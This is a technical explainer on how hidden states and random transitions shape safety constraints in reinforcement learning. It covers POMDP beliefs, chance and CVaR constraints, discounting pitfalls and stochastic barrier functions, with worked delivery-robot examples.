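# How partial observability and stochastic transitions change safety constraints in reinforcement learning

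## Hidden states, random outcomes and safety rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward alone is a poor guide where some mistakes are too harmful to make even once, so engineers often add a safety constraint, a rule about which situations the agent must avoid or how often it may end up in them. An agent that knows what state the world is in and what each action will do can check every action against the rule before taking it. Most agents lack at least one of these kinds of knowledge. The state may be hidden from the agent, which researchers call partial observability. Or its actions may have random outcomes, so that the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, which researchers call stochastic transitions.

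Real robots usually face both hidden states and random outcomes. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot that must find its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The first error comes from its wheels and the second from its sensors, but a few lines of mathematics can convert either kind of uncertainty into the other. An account of how each affects a safety rule must therefore first establish what difference remains after the conversion.

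### When the agent sees the state

The standard model of random outcomes is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in, though it may be very unsure what its actions will do.

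A policy is a rule that picks the next action, or the probability of each action, from what the agent has seen. Researchers usually look for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below one. If a designer knows the transition function T and the reward function R, they can compute such a policy in advance, which is called planning. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing T and has to learn from the results of its actions.

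Random outcomes can be easy to handle when the agent can fully observe its state. In an example from Suilen's *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2025), a car drives through a grid of wet roads towards a castle. With probability 0.1, it slides two cells ahead instead of one, so it may overshoot a junction. But the car always sees which cell it is in, so a policy that assigns one direction to each cell is enough, and it needs no memory. If the car overshoots, it turns round and tries again, and the probability that it misses the junction forever is zero.

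A safety rule marks some states as unsafe. It may forbid any chance of reaching them, cap that chance, or cap the average total of some safety cost. Which of these makes sense depends on the uncertainty.

Consider a delivery robot that comes to a corner in a corridor. In the random version of the story a person stands there in plain view. The robot can wait, or it can drive past. Its wheels may slip as it does so, and then it hits the person. In the notation above:

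T(person in view, drive past, collision) = 0.01

T(person in view, drive past, safely past) = 0.99

This robot already observes the full state, so better sensors would not help it. One drive in a hundred still ends in a collision because the outcomes of its actions are random.

### When the agent sees only observations

Now let the corner be a blind one. In the hidden version the wheels are perfectly reliable, but the robot cannot see round the corner. With probability 0.1 a person is standing there, and if so, driving on hits them for certain. If nobody is there, driving on is perfectly safe. The transition function for driving on contains only zeros and ones:

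T(occupied, drive on, collision) = 1

T(empty, drive on, safely past) = 1

What the robot lacks is the knowledge of which line applies. It can, however, first take a camera reading, "clear" or "occupied", which is right 90% of the time. (Suppose a mirror on the wall gives the camera a poor view of the far side.)

Researchers model this case as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends the MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a leads to state s′. For the robot, O(occupied, take reading, "occupied") = 0.9 and O(empty, take reading, "occupied") = 0.1. Taking a reading does not change whether the corner is occupied. A POMDP also includes an initial probability for each state, here 0.1 for occupied and 0.9 for empty.

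The agent no longer receives the state, so its policy can depend only on its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) states the exact condition that a policy must make the same choice after any two courses of events that produce the same observations and actions. This condition is the main difficulty for safety rules, because a rule may depend on a state the agent cannot observe. For example, the robot cannot follow the rule "drive on only if the corner is empty" before it has taken a reading, because its history is the same whether the corner is empty or occupied, and it must therefore act the same way in both cases.

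Suilen's car has the same problem when its position is hidden. Suppose it can sense only which directions the road continues in. Two stretches of vertical road then look identical, but the car must go south on one and north on the other, so no policy that uses only the current observation can be right on both. If the car remembers that it started in the top left corner, it can work out which junction it has reached. Memory may not be enough on a wet road, because after driving east along the bottom, the car may stop at the first junction or slide past it to another that looks the same. Suilen's solution is a route that works from both.

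### From a history to a belief

Histories grow with every step, and most of what they contain is of no use. The agent can compress a history into a belief: the probability it should give to each state, given everything it has seen and done. Write b(s) for the probability of state s before the latest step. After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

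The sum on the right is the probability that the action led to s′, added up over every possible previous state. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The denominator is the overall probability of that observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Taking a reading moves nothing, so the prediction step leaves the probability that someone is there unchanged. If the camera reports "clear", the robot would get that reading with an occupied corner with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and with an empty one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that someone is there drops to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. If the camera reports "occupied", the two products are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the new probability is exactly 0.5. The probability is only 0.5, even though the camera is 90% accurate, because empty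 corners are nine times as common as occupied ones, so false alarms are as frequent as true ones.

The robot gets the reading "clear" with probability 0.82 and "occupied" with probability 0.18. The average of the two new beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.1, the same as the robot's initial belief. Taking a reading doesn't change how many corners are occupied, but it separates them into a large group where driving on is fairly safe and a small group where it is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The robot benefits by treating the two groups differently.

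Further readings distinguish occupied corners from clear ones more reliably, provided the camera's errors are independent. The odds that a corner is occupied start at 1 to 9. Each "clear" reading divides them by nine, so they fall to 1 to 81 after one reading and 1 to 729 after two, but they never reach zero.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so further detail about past actions and observations would give the agent no more information about the present state. A policy can therefore map beliefs to actions without losing expected reward. Keeping only the most likely state would discard the degree of doubt, which the agent needs to decide whether to look again before it acts.

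Another of their examples has both hidden states and random outcomes. Four squares lie in a row from west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The actions east and west succeed with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent moves the opposite way. It stays put if a move would take it off the row. The agent begins with a belief of one third for each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is probably in square 4, but squares 1 and 2 keep some probability however many times it moves east without seeing the goal, because any of the moves may have failed.

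### From a belief to its support

The agent doesn't need these exact probabilities to follow the strictest safety rules. If a collision must have probability zero, a 0.012 probability that the corner is occupied matters as much as a 0.5 probability, so the agent only needs to know whether someone might be there. The set of states to which a belief assigns a probability above zero is called its belief support. These are the states that the history has not ruled out.

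After action a and observation o, the current support B is replaced by the set of every state s′ that the world could have reached from some state in B by action a, and in which o was a possible observation. In symbols, s′ belongs to the new support if O(s′, a, o) > 0 and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for at least one s in B. This update doesn't use Bayes' rule. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that it requires only the graph of the model, which shows what can lead to what, so an agent can carry it out without knowing any probabilities. A model with n states has at most 2^n − 1 supports, which is a large but finite number, whereas even two states allow infinitely many beliefs.

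At the corner, the support of the robot's belief (the set of states with nonzero probability) is {occupied, empty}. Fifty readings that all agree would greatly change the probabilities of the two states, but the support would stay the same because a camera that can err never rules out either state. With an infallible camera, one reading would reduce the support to a single state.

In the row of squares, the support also depends on whether outcomes are random. If moves never fail, an agent that starts on square 1, 2 or 4 and goes east without seeing the goal must now be on 2 or 4, because starting on 2 would have taken it to the goal. If it goes east again and still doesn't see the goal, it must be on square 4, so it knows its exact position after two moves. If moves fail one time in ten, the support stays {1, 2, 4} forever. Random outcomes can therefore keep a state hidden that reliable actions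 would have revealed.

### Either one without the other

The two uncertainties interact in that example, but each can occur without the other. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, treats uncertainty from sensing and uncertainty about the effects of actions as separate dimensions of agent design. The robot can therefore be in any of four cases: neither uncertainty, sensing uncertainty alone, effect uncertainty alone, or both.

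| | The robot sees the state | The robot receives only observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions have fixed results** | Reliable wheels, person in plain view. The robot knows in advance whether driving on will hit them. | Reliable wheels, blind corner. Driving on hits anyone who is there; the robot does not know whether anyone is. |
| **Actions have random results** | Wheels that may slip, person in plain view. The robot knows all there is to know, and driving past hits the person with probability 0.01. | Wheels that may slip, blind corner. The robot knows neither who is there nor what its wheels will do. |

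People tend to overlook the top right cell. Even when every action has a fixed result in a given state, an agent with poor sensors may be unable to predict what will happen.

### Turning each uncertainty into the other

So far the distinction looks secure. The first conversion shakes it from one side, by making hidden states disappear.

Treating the agent's belief as the state turns any POMDP into an ordinary MDP, called the belief MDP, because the agent always knows its own belief. The belief MDP has the same actions as the POMDP. Action a leads from belief b to belief b′ with the probability of receiving an observation that turns b into b′. The reward for an action is the POMDP's reward averaged over the belief, Σ_s b(s) R(s, a).

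When the robot's states are beliefs, both the presence of a person behind the blind corner and the picture from the camera become random outcomes. Each belief state is labelled with the probability that the robot hits someone if it drives on. The robot starts in state "0.1". If it takes a camera reading, it moves to state "0.012" with probability 0.82 and to state "0.5" with probability 0.18. Driving on from "0.5" is a random transition with two equally likely outcomes, just like a slip of the wheels.

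Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the reward averaged over the agent's belief is the true expected reward, because beliefs computed from a correct model match the true frequencies. This soundly answers the worry they raise, that the agent seems to earn credit merely for believing that it is in a good state. But the argument depends on a correct model, so a safety guarantee proved in the belief MDP holds in the world only as far as the model behind the beliefs is right.

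The second conversion works in the opposite direction and removes random outcomes. A computer simulates a random event with a fixed procedure and a supply of random numbers. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) makes those numbers an explicit input, so the procedure becomes a function g(s, a, p) that returns the next state given the state s, the action a and a number p between 0 and 1. For example, if an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, g returns the first state when p is at most 1/3 and the second otherwise.

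Ng and Jordan then move the random numbers into the state. Each state of the new model, (s, p₁, p₂, p₃, …), consists of the old state s followed by an infinite sequence of numbers, all drawn uniformly and independently at the start. Action a leads to (s′, p₂, p₃, …), where s′ = g(s, a, p₁), so each step is deterministic and uses up one number. The policy sees s but none of the p's. Every policy produces the same sequences of s with the same probabilities as before, so it keeps its value. This turns any MDP or POMDP into a POMDP with deterministic transitions, in which only the starting state is random.

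For the robot with the slipping wheels, we can define g to return a collision when p is 0.01 or less and a safe passage when it is more. When the robot arrives at the corner, it can see the person but not the value of p, which already determines whether the next drive will hit them. Mathematically, this is the same as the blind corner, because the result is fixed and the robot does not know it.

Ng and Jordan drew the random numbers in advance so that they could try every candidate policy on the same draws and search for the one with the best score. Their construction also bears on how to classify uncertainty. An earlier edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* says that the dimension for the effects of actions makes sense only when the agent sees the whole state, since otherwise a random effect can always be described as a fixed effect of some unobserved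 feature. The book keeps this dimension separate from the one for observability largely because so many methods exist for problems with random effects and a visible state. Sensor noise can be moved into the hidden state in the same way. Junges and colleagues give each state a single fixed observation and note that more general observation functions reduce to this form. For the robot, the hidden state would include whether the camera is about to err.

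### What still separates them

Suppose one coin has been tossed and covered with a cup, and a second has not been tossed yet. Someone who must bet immediately should give even odds on both and has no reason to prefer either coin. If the bettor can lift the cup first, they will know how the first coin landed, but the odds on the second will still be even because it hasn't been tossed.

The coins differ in whether the bettor can learn the result before betting. Whether the coin has already been tossed doesn't by itself affect the choice. If the cup is glued to the table, the tossed coin is no better than the untossed one. Similarly, without its camera, the robot at the blind corner hits someone with probability 0.1 if it drives, exactly as if the person stood in plain view and its wheels were ten times as slippery. With the camera, the robot can separate that risk into two cases, with collision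 probabilities of 0.012 and 0.5, and choose differently in each, which it couldn't do if the risk came from slipping wheels. The hidden numbers in Ng and Jordan's construction are also unavailable when choosing an action. Their policies receive s and never p, and this restriction keeps the converted model equivalent to the original.

Researchers have also studied agents that see random outcomes before they act. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) describes an MDP in a way similar to Ng and Jordan. At each step, a randomly drawn table lists the next state for every state and action. In an ordinary MDP, the agent cannot see this table until it has acted. An agent with look-ahead sees it before acting, either for the coming step or for several steps. Forecasts and good simulators provide similar information in everyday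 settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (2024) gives the example of a traveler who must treat the roads leaving a junction as random until reaching it, then sees which are open and can choose among them.

With one step of look-ahead, the slipping robot can see whether its wheels would slip if it drove past now. In 99 moments out of 100 they would not, so it goes. Otherwise, it waits for the next moment, when the outcomes are drawn again. Its probability of hitting the person is zero, even though the transition function T still includes the 0.01 chance of slipping. The risk came from having to choose before the outcome was disclosed. However, Pla and colleagues show that exact planning with two or more steps of look-ahead is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. They also give an efficient method that comes close to the best plan.

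When a robot can learn about a hazard before acting, a safety rule can require it to do so. At the blind corner, the rule can require the robot to take one reading before it drives, or two, or as many as it needs to bring the probability it assigns to a hazard below a threshold. No reading can reveal in advance whether a wheel will slip at random, so for that risk the rule can only limit which actions the robot takes.

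How long an agent should gather information before acting depends on the accuracy of its sensor. In a problem that Kaelbling and colleagues use to illustrate POMDP policies, an agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can listen as often as it likes, for a small penalty each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The best long-run policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, when the probability of being right about the side is about 0.97. If the accuracy of listening falls to 65%, the agent has to wait for a lead of five. Listening helps because the tiger stays put while the agent gathers evidence. A robot that knows its wheels slip one time in a hundred can't learn about the next slip from the last one, because each of Ng and Jordan's hidden numbers is used for only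 one step and is independent of the others.

Information can also arrive too late, or only through a harmful action. POMDPs do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, and Kaelbling and colleagues remark that nearly every action does both. Their robot may learn that a corridor is a dead end by crashing into the wall. Similarly, a robot that drives round the blind corner without looking may learn that someone is there only when it is too late to avoid hitting them. If an agent can find out whether an action breaks a safety rule only by taking it, the hidden fact is effectively random to the agent.

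The same risk can be modelled as a hidden state or as randomness, depending on what the agent can sense. The delivery robot in Poole and Mackworth's book has to learn how slippery a floor is from how shiny it looks. Suppose that one floor in ten is wet, and that driving past a person ends in a collision with probability 0.1 on a wet floor and never on a dry one. The average risk over all floors is 0.01, the same as in the random version of the example. A designer who knows only this average will write 0.01 into the transition function and treat it as irreducible. Adding a sensor for shininess lets the designer replace part of the randomness with a hidden state and have the robot stop on wet floors. Putting a probability in the transition function assumes that the agent can't find out more before it acts, and a better sensor may make that assumption false.

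A third kind of uncertainty, which Suilen calls epistemic, comes from not knowing the probabilities. More data can reduce it. One head in two tosses and 500 heads in 1,000 both suggest a probability of one half, but the second estimate is much more reliable. The robot example assumes that the probabilities 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9 are known. A robot that had to learn them while working would put the people in the corridor at risk as it collected data.

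## Random outcomes: from never to a limit on risk

Even if the designer knows every probability in the model and the robot sees the whole state, the designer still has to decide what "never hit a person" means. The robot whose wheels slip one time in a hundred can obey that rule literally by waiting until the person in the corridor has left. But if someone is always standing there, the robot never delivers anything. A designer who wants deliveries therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and over what period.

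The chance of a hit grows with the length of the period. If slips are independent, the robot completes n passes without a hit with probability 0.99^n. For 100 passes that is 0.366, so the chance of at least one hit is 63%. A designer who accepts a 5% chance of any hit can allow five passes (4.9%) but not six (5.9%). To keep the chance at 5% over 100 passes, the robot would need wheels that slip with probability p on each pass, where (1 − p)^100 = 0.95. That gives p ≈ 0.0005, or about one slip in 2,000 passes.

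### Five ways to write the rule

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven mathematical forms of safety rule and works out how they relate. These forms, together with those in the literature on tail risk, reduce to five basic ones. The five run roughly from strictest to loosest, although changing a threshold can reverse the order.

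Let U be the set of unsafe states, and let a run consist of H steps, numbered from t = 0 to H − 1, with the world in state s_t at step t. An absolute rule leaves no probability for unsafe states:

Pr(s_t ∈ U for some t) = 0

Any nonzero chance of a slip breaks the rule, whether it is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

A per-step limit caps the risk of each action separately. In every state s that the agent visits, the action a that it takes must satisfy

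Σ_{s′ ∈ U} T(s, a, s′) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.01, the rule doesn't limit how many times the slipping robot may drive past people. If each pass carries a 1% risk of hitting someone, the robot can comply with the rule on every pass and still have a 99% probability of hitting someone within 500 passes.

A risk limit, which control theorists call a joint chance constraint, covers the run as a whole:

Pr(s_t ∈ U for some t) ≤ δ

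This rule, which allowed five passes but not six, lets the agent use its risk allowance unevenly. For example, the agent could make one urgent pass over a wet floor at a risk of 0.04 and then wait. A per-step limit of 0.0005 would also keep the total risk of 100 passes below 5%, but it would forbid that urgent pass.

The last two forms measure how much harm occurs. Let c(s, a) be a safety cost, such as 1 for each hit, and let C be its total over a run. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of C over the worst fraction ε of runs. A CVaR limit requires CVaR_ε(C) ≤ ℓ for some threshold ℓ. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard formula

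CVaR_ε(C) = min_η ( η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε )

The minimum occurs when η is the cost at which the worst fraction ε of runs begins, and the other term adds the average excess over η in those runs. Suppose the robot makes 100 passes, each with a 0.01 chance of hitting a person, and carries on after a hit. It then hits one person per run on average, and about 3.4 on average in the worst 5% of runs.

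An expected-cost limit, one of the most popular forms in reinforcement learning, caps the plain average:

E[C] ≤ ℓ

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a CVaR limit because an average does not capture the tail of the cost distribution. For example, a robot that hits one person in every run averages one hit per run, and so does a robot that hits nobody in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 people in the other. Their CVaR at the 5% level is 1 for the first robot and 20 for the second.

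### From expected violations to risk

A simple inequality connects the average number of violations to the risk of having any. Let N be the number of steps that a run spends in unsafe states. If the run has no violation, N is 0, and otherwise N is at least 1. A variable that equals 1 when any violation occurs and 0 when none does can therefore never exceed N. Taking averages of both gives

Pr(s_t ∈ U for some t) ≤ E[N] = Σ_t Pr(s_t ∈ U)

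Wachi and colleagues use the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, to show that a limit on the expected number of violations, E[N], is a conservative stand-in for a limit on whole-run risk, the probability of at least one violation during the run. Any policy that keeps E[N] below δ also keeps this risk below δ. Whole-run risk does not split into a sum over steps, but E[N] does, as total reward does, so ordinary planning and learning methods can handle a limit on E[N].

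The bound is nearly exact when violations are rare and independent. For 100 passes, each with a 0.0005 probability of violation, the bound is 0.05 and the true risk is 0.0488. If the probability is 0.01 per pass, the true risk is 0.63, but the bound is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

The expected number of violations, E[N], can also be far higher than the risk of any violation when violations come in clusters. Suppose that in one run out of 100 the robot gets stuck in front of a fire exit and blocks it for 20 steps. Then E[N] is 0.2, and a limit of 0.05 on E[N] would rule this policy out, although its risk of any violation is only 0.01. If the run ends at the first violation, N is always 0 or 1, so limiting E[N] is the same as limiting the risk of any violation.

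In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) use the same inequality to turn a limit on whole-run risk into a limit on average risk per step. If the probability of being in an unsafe state, averaged over the H steps, is at most δ/H, the whole-run risk is at most δ. For 100 steps and a 5% limit, an average of at most 0.0005 per step is enough. They also point out that whole-run safety is stricter than the requirement used in some earlier work, which was safety with probability 1 − δ at each step separately.

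CVaR limits have implications of their own. Tangri and Calliess note that any policy with CVaR_ε(C) ≤ ℓ also satisfies Pr(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. It satisfies E[C] ≤ ℓ as well, because the average over the worst runs is never below the average over all runs, a fact that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses to obtain a stronger warning signal during training. The converse fails in both cases. The difference is easy to see if the robot's run ends at its first hit, so that C is 1 with some probability p and 0 otherwise. For p up to ε, the CVaR is then p/ε. With ℓ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the rules allow the following:

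| Rule | Largest allowed probability of a hit in the run | Passes allowed at 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR limit, CVaR_0.05(C) ≤ 0.5 | 0.025 | 2 |
| Risk limit, Pr(C > 0.5) ≤ 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Expected-cost limit, E[C] ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 | 68 |
| Per-step limit, δ = 0.01 | no cap | any number |

If the designer lowers the expected-cost threshold to 0.05, that rule also allows exactly five passes. The erratic robot that hits 100 people in one run out of 100 meets the risk limit in the table but breaks the expected-cost limit, because it averages one hit per run. Which form is stricter therefore depends on the thresholds and on how violations cluster.

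Sometimes a designer knows only the mean μ and the variance σ² of the total cost. Tangri and Calliess then use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and variance:

Pr(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

Over 100 passes, each with a 0.01 probability of a hit, the number of hits has mean 1 and variance 0.99. The inequality bounds the probability of four or more hits at about 0.10, but the true probability is 0.018. A rule based on this bound is even stricter than the CVaR limit, so it rejects some policies that are safe enough.

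### What discounting hides

All these totals weight every step equally. Researchers often discount safety costs as they discount rewards, replacing C with Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t). Wachi and colleagues explain that this is attractive because, if rewards and costs share a discount factor, a designer can merge them into a single reward with a weight on the cost and apply standard methods.

Discounting can make a safety limit far too weak, because later violations count for less. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 50 counts for 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Suppose a designer limits the discounted number of hits to 0.05. A robot that drives safely through step 50 and then hits someone at every later step has a discounted total of 0.9^51/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.046, which is within the limit.

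Another piece of arithmetic from Wachi and colleagues shows where the slack comes from. To follow a cap on total cost step by step, an agent can keep track of its remaining allowance η, which starts at the threshold. After each step it updates

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c(s_t, a_t)) / γ

Without discounting, the allowance can only shrink, but with γ = 0.9 the unused part grows by 11% at every step. An unused allowance of 0.05 exceeds 1 after 29 steps, so the constraint then permits an action that is certain to cause a hit.

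Paternain and colleagues relate a discounted total to an ordinary total over a run of random length. If the run has probability 1 − γ of ending after each step, it reaches step t with probability γ^t, which is the weight discounting gives that step. For γ = 0.9, the average run lasts ten steps. A discounted limit therefore suits a robot that someone may switch off at any moment, but is a poor rule for one that will work all day.

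They also show how to recover a safety guarantee for a chosen period. If the discounted expected number of violations is at most δγ^M, the agent stays safe through step M with probability at least 1 − δ, but the guarantee doesn't cover later steps. A lower γ requires a stricter limit. For M = 50 and δ = 0.05, the limit must be 0.00026 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.03 at γ = 0.99.

A more recent result measures what a designer loses by discounting without this correction. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn a risk limit over H steps into a cumulative cost. Each step in an unsafe state costs 1 − δ/H, each step in a safe state earns back δ/H, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, the total is N − δ, so the condition reduces to E[N] ≤ δ and the union bound delivers the risk limit exactly. With discounting,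 the guaranteed cap on the risk rises from δ to δκ, where κ is the average of γ^(−t) over the H steps. The error satisfies

δ(κ − 1) ≤ δ(H − 1)(1 − γ) / (2γ^(H−1))

For 100 steps and an intended limit of 5%, the cap becomes 5.3% at γ = 0.999 and 8.6% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, κ is about 3,400, which puts the cap far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A designer can restore the 5% limit by dividing the allowance δ/H by κ, which makes the rule more conservative. Mestres and colleagues still used discounting in their robot experiments because training worked better with it. Training directly on whether a run contained any violation tended to stall, possibly because that signal is sparse. The conversion also works in only one direction, because a policy may meet the risk limit and still fail the cumulative version, as the robot at the fire exit does.

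### When no policy can keep an absolute rule

A risk limit is optional for the delivery robot, because it could always wait. In a model with finitely many states, an agent can keep an absolute rule forever if it starts in a set of safe states where every state has an action that is certain to keep the agent in the set. "Person in view" belongs to such a set as long as waiting is perfectly safe. But suppose the robot is parked on a ramp above the person, its brake has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each second, and it has no better option. Its risk is then about 8% over a day and 100% over unlimited time. No policy can satisfy the absolute rule in this case, and a good brake violates it just as a bad one does.

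Engineers meet this problem routinely, because they often model disturbances with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which gives some probability to errors of any size. For example, a robot might have to stay within a corridor one metre wide. At each step it aims for the centre line and misses by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. An error of more than 50 centimetres takes it out of the corridor, with a probability of about 5.7 in ten million at each step. Aiming anywhere else raises this probability, so the chance of staying inside for n steps is at most (1 − 0.00000057)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. At ten steps a second, the robot leaves the corridor after about two days on average.

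Under unbounded disturbances, a system that runs forever will leave any bounded safe region with probability 1, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*).

Both conditions matter. If the safe region is unbounded, a robot may be able to keep driving further from a hazard, so its total risk stays above zero but below 1. If the disturbances have a hard upper limit, an absolute rule may be achievable. Real wheels don't slide ten metres in a tenth of a second, so the impossibility results partly from choosing a normal distribution. But to assume a hard limit, the designer must know what it is, and a robot that guards against the worst conceivable slide at every step may hardly move. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) adds that guarantees for all time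 under bounded disturbances don't reflect different levels of risk.

### A theorem that went too far

Much of the work on noise and safety uses barrier functions. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot approaching a person, h could be the distance between them minus a safety margin. Without noise, a controller stays safe if it always ensures

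h(next state) ≥ α h(current state)

for some fixed α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a robot with two metres to spare must keep at least one metre after the next step and half a metre after the step that follows. The margin may shrink for ever, but it never falls below zero. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is that h falls no faster than at the rate h itself, so that a margin h(0) is still at least h(0)e^(−t) at time t.

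Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended this condition to systems under continuous random noise. He required the average rate of change of h to be at least −h, and concluded in Theorem 3 that the system then remains safe for all time with probability 1. Had this result held, a controller of limited strength could have met an absolute safety constraint despite Gaussian noise.

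*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem, which Clark had originally published, using one of the simplest random processes. The counterexample is Brownian motion on a line, a continuous random path whose displacement after time t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t. The safe region is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The path has no tendency to go up or down, so the average rate of change of h is zero. This is at least −h everywhere in the safe region, so the theorem's condition holds. Yet a path that starts at zero is negative at any given later time with probability one half. Even from x = 1, well inside the region, the path crosses zero within one unit of time with probability 0.32, and it eventually crosses with certainty.

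The proof had a subtle flaw. It split time at the successive moments when h rose above or fell below a chosen level, and used induction to prove the desired inequality on each interval between crossings. This covers all time only if the crossing times keep moving forward. When Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval immediately afterward, however short. The successive crossing times therefore all coincide, and the induction never gets past that moment.

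So and colleagues also repair the condition. Let m be the average rate of change of h and v the strength of the noise in h. It is sufficient that

m − v²/h ≥ −h² a(h)

where a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. The new term v²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the controller must push the system away from the boundary with a force that also grows without limit. Even an unlimited force may be too weak. If the ratio m/v² grows like 1/√h near the boundary, the system still has a positive probability of reaching it. If it grows like k/h with k at least one half, or faster than 1/h, the system never does.

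The repaired condition uses a related construction from Clark's paper, the reciprocal barrier function, which tends to infinity at the boundary. Using a new method, So and colleagues proved that this condition does guarantee safety with probability 1. In his 2025 reply, Clark agreed that Theorem 3 is incorrect and supplied a corrected proof for the reciprocal version. Five papers cited by So and colleagues had already used the false guarantee.

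Safety with probability 1 is possible here, unlike for the robot in the corridor, because continuous noise arrives in arbitrarily small increments and the controller can respond before the path reaches the boundary. But a robot that acts ten times a second cannot respond to what happens between actions, and no motor supplies unlimited force. For real machines, the repair is therefore more useful as an explanation of what certainty would require than as a way to achieve it.

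### Safety for a limited time

Recent work mostly gives up certainty and bounds the probability of leaving the safe region within a fixed number of steps K. This is a risk limit with the unsafe region as U. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, start from a known bound of this kind. Suppose that h never exceeds some value h_max, and that at each step the controller keeps the average of h at the next state at or above αh. Then, from a starting state x₀,

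Pr(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − α^K h(x₀)/h_max

The proof uses the quantity W_k = h_max/α^K − h(x_k)/α^k. It is never negative, its average never rises from one step to the next, and it exceeds h_max/α^K if the system leaves the safe region. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that such a quantity ever exceeds a level λ is at most W_0/λ. Setting λ = h_max/α^K gives the bound. For a robot that starts at h_max with α = 0.999, the bound is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Fushimi and colleagues replace the linear expression in W with more flexible functions to get tighter bounds, and also extend the method to unbounded safe regions.

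*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a simpler guarantee and reverses the barrier function, so that its value is at least 1 in unsafe states. The probability of remaining safe for K steps is at least 1 − (η + βK), where η is an upper bound on the function's starting value and β is an upper bound on its average increase per step. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0004, a system remains safe for 100 steps with probability at least 95%. Each further step lowers this bound by 0.0004, much as each step uses up part of a risk budget under the union bound.

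Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, limit the probability at each step directly. From any safe state, the controller must choose an action for which h(next state) ≥ αh(current state) holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The system then remains safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. To keep the total risk below ε, the designer therefore needs

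δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H)

For a 5% limit over 100 steps, δ is about 0.0005, the same as for the delivery robot's 100 passes. Software can check the condition before each action, as a shield does.

The guarantee can be very loose. In simulations of a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor, setting δ = 0.1 over 20 steps guaranteed safety with a probability of only 0.12. In 400 runs of each variant of the method, the robot left the corridor far less often than the 88% of runs the guarantee permits. The paper attributes the gap partly to limited information about the noise and partly to bounds that apply to one state at a time instead of the whole run.

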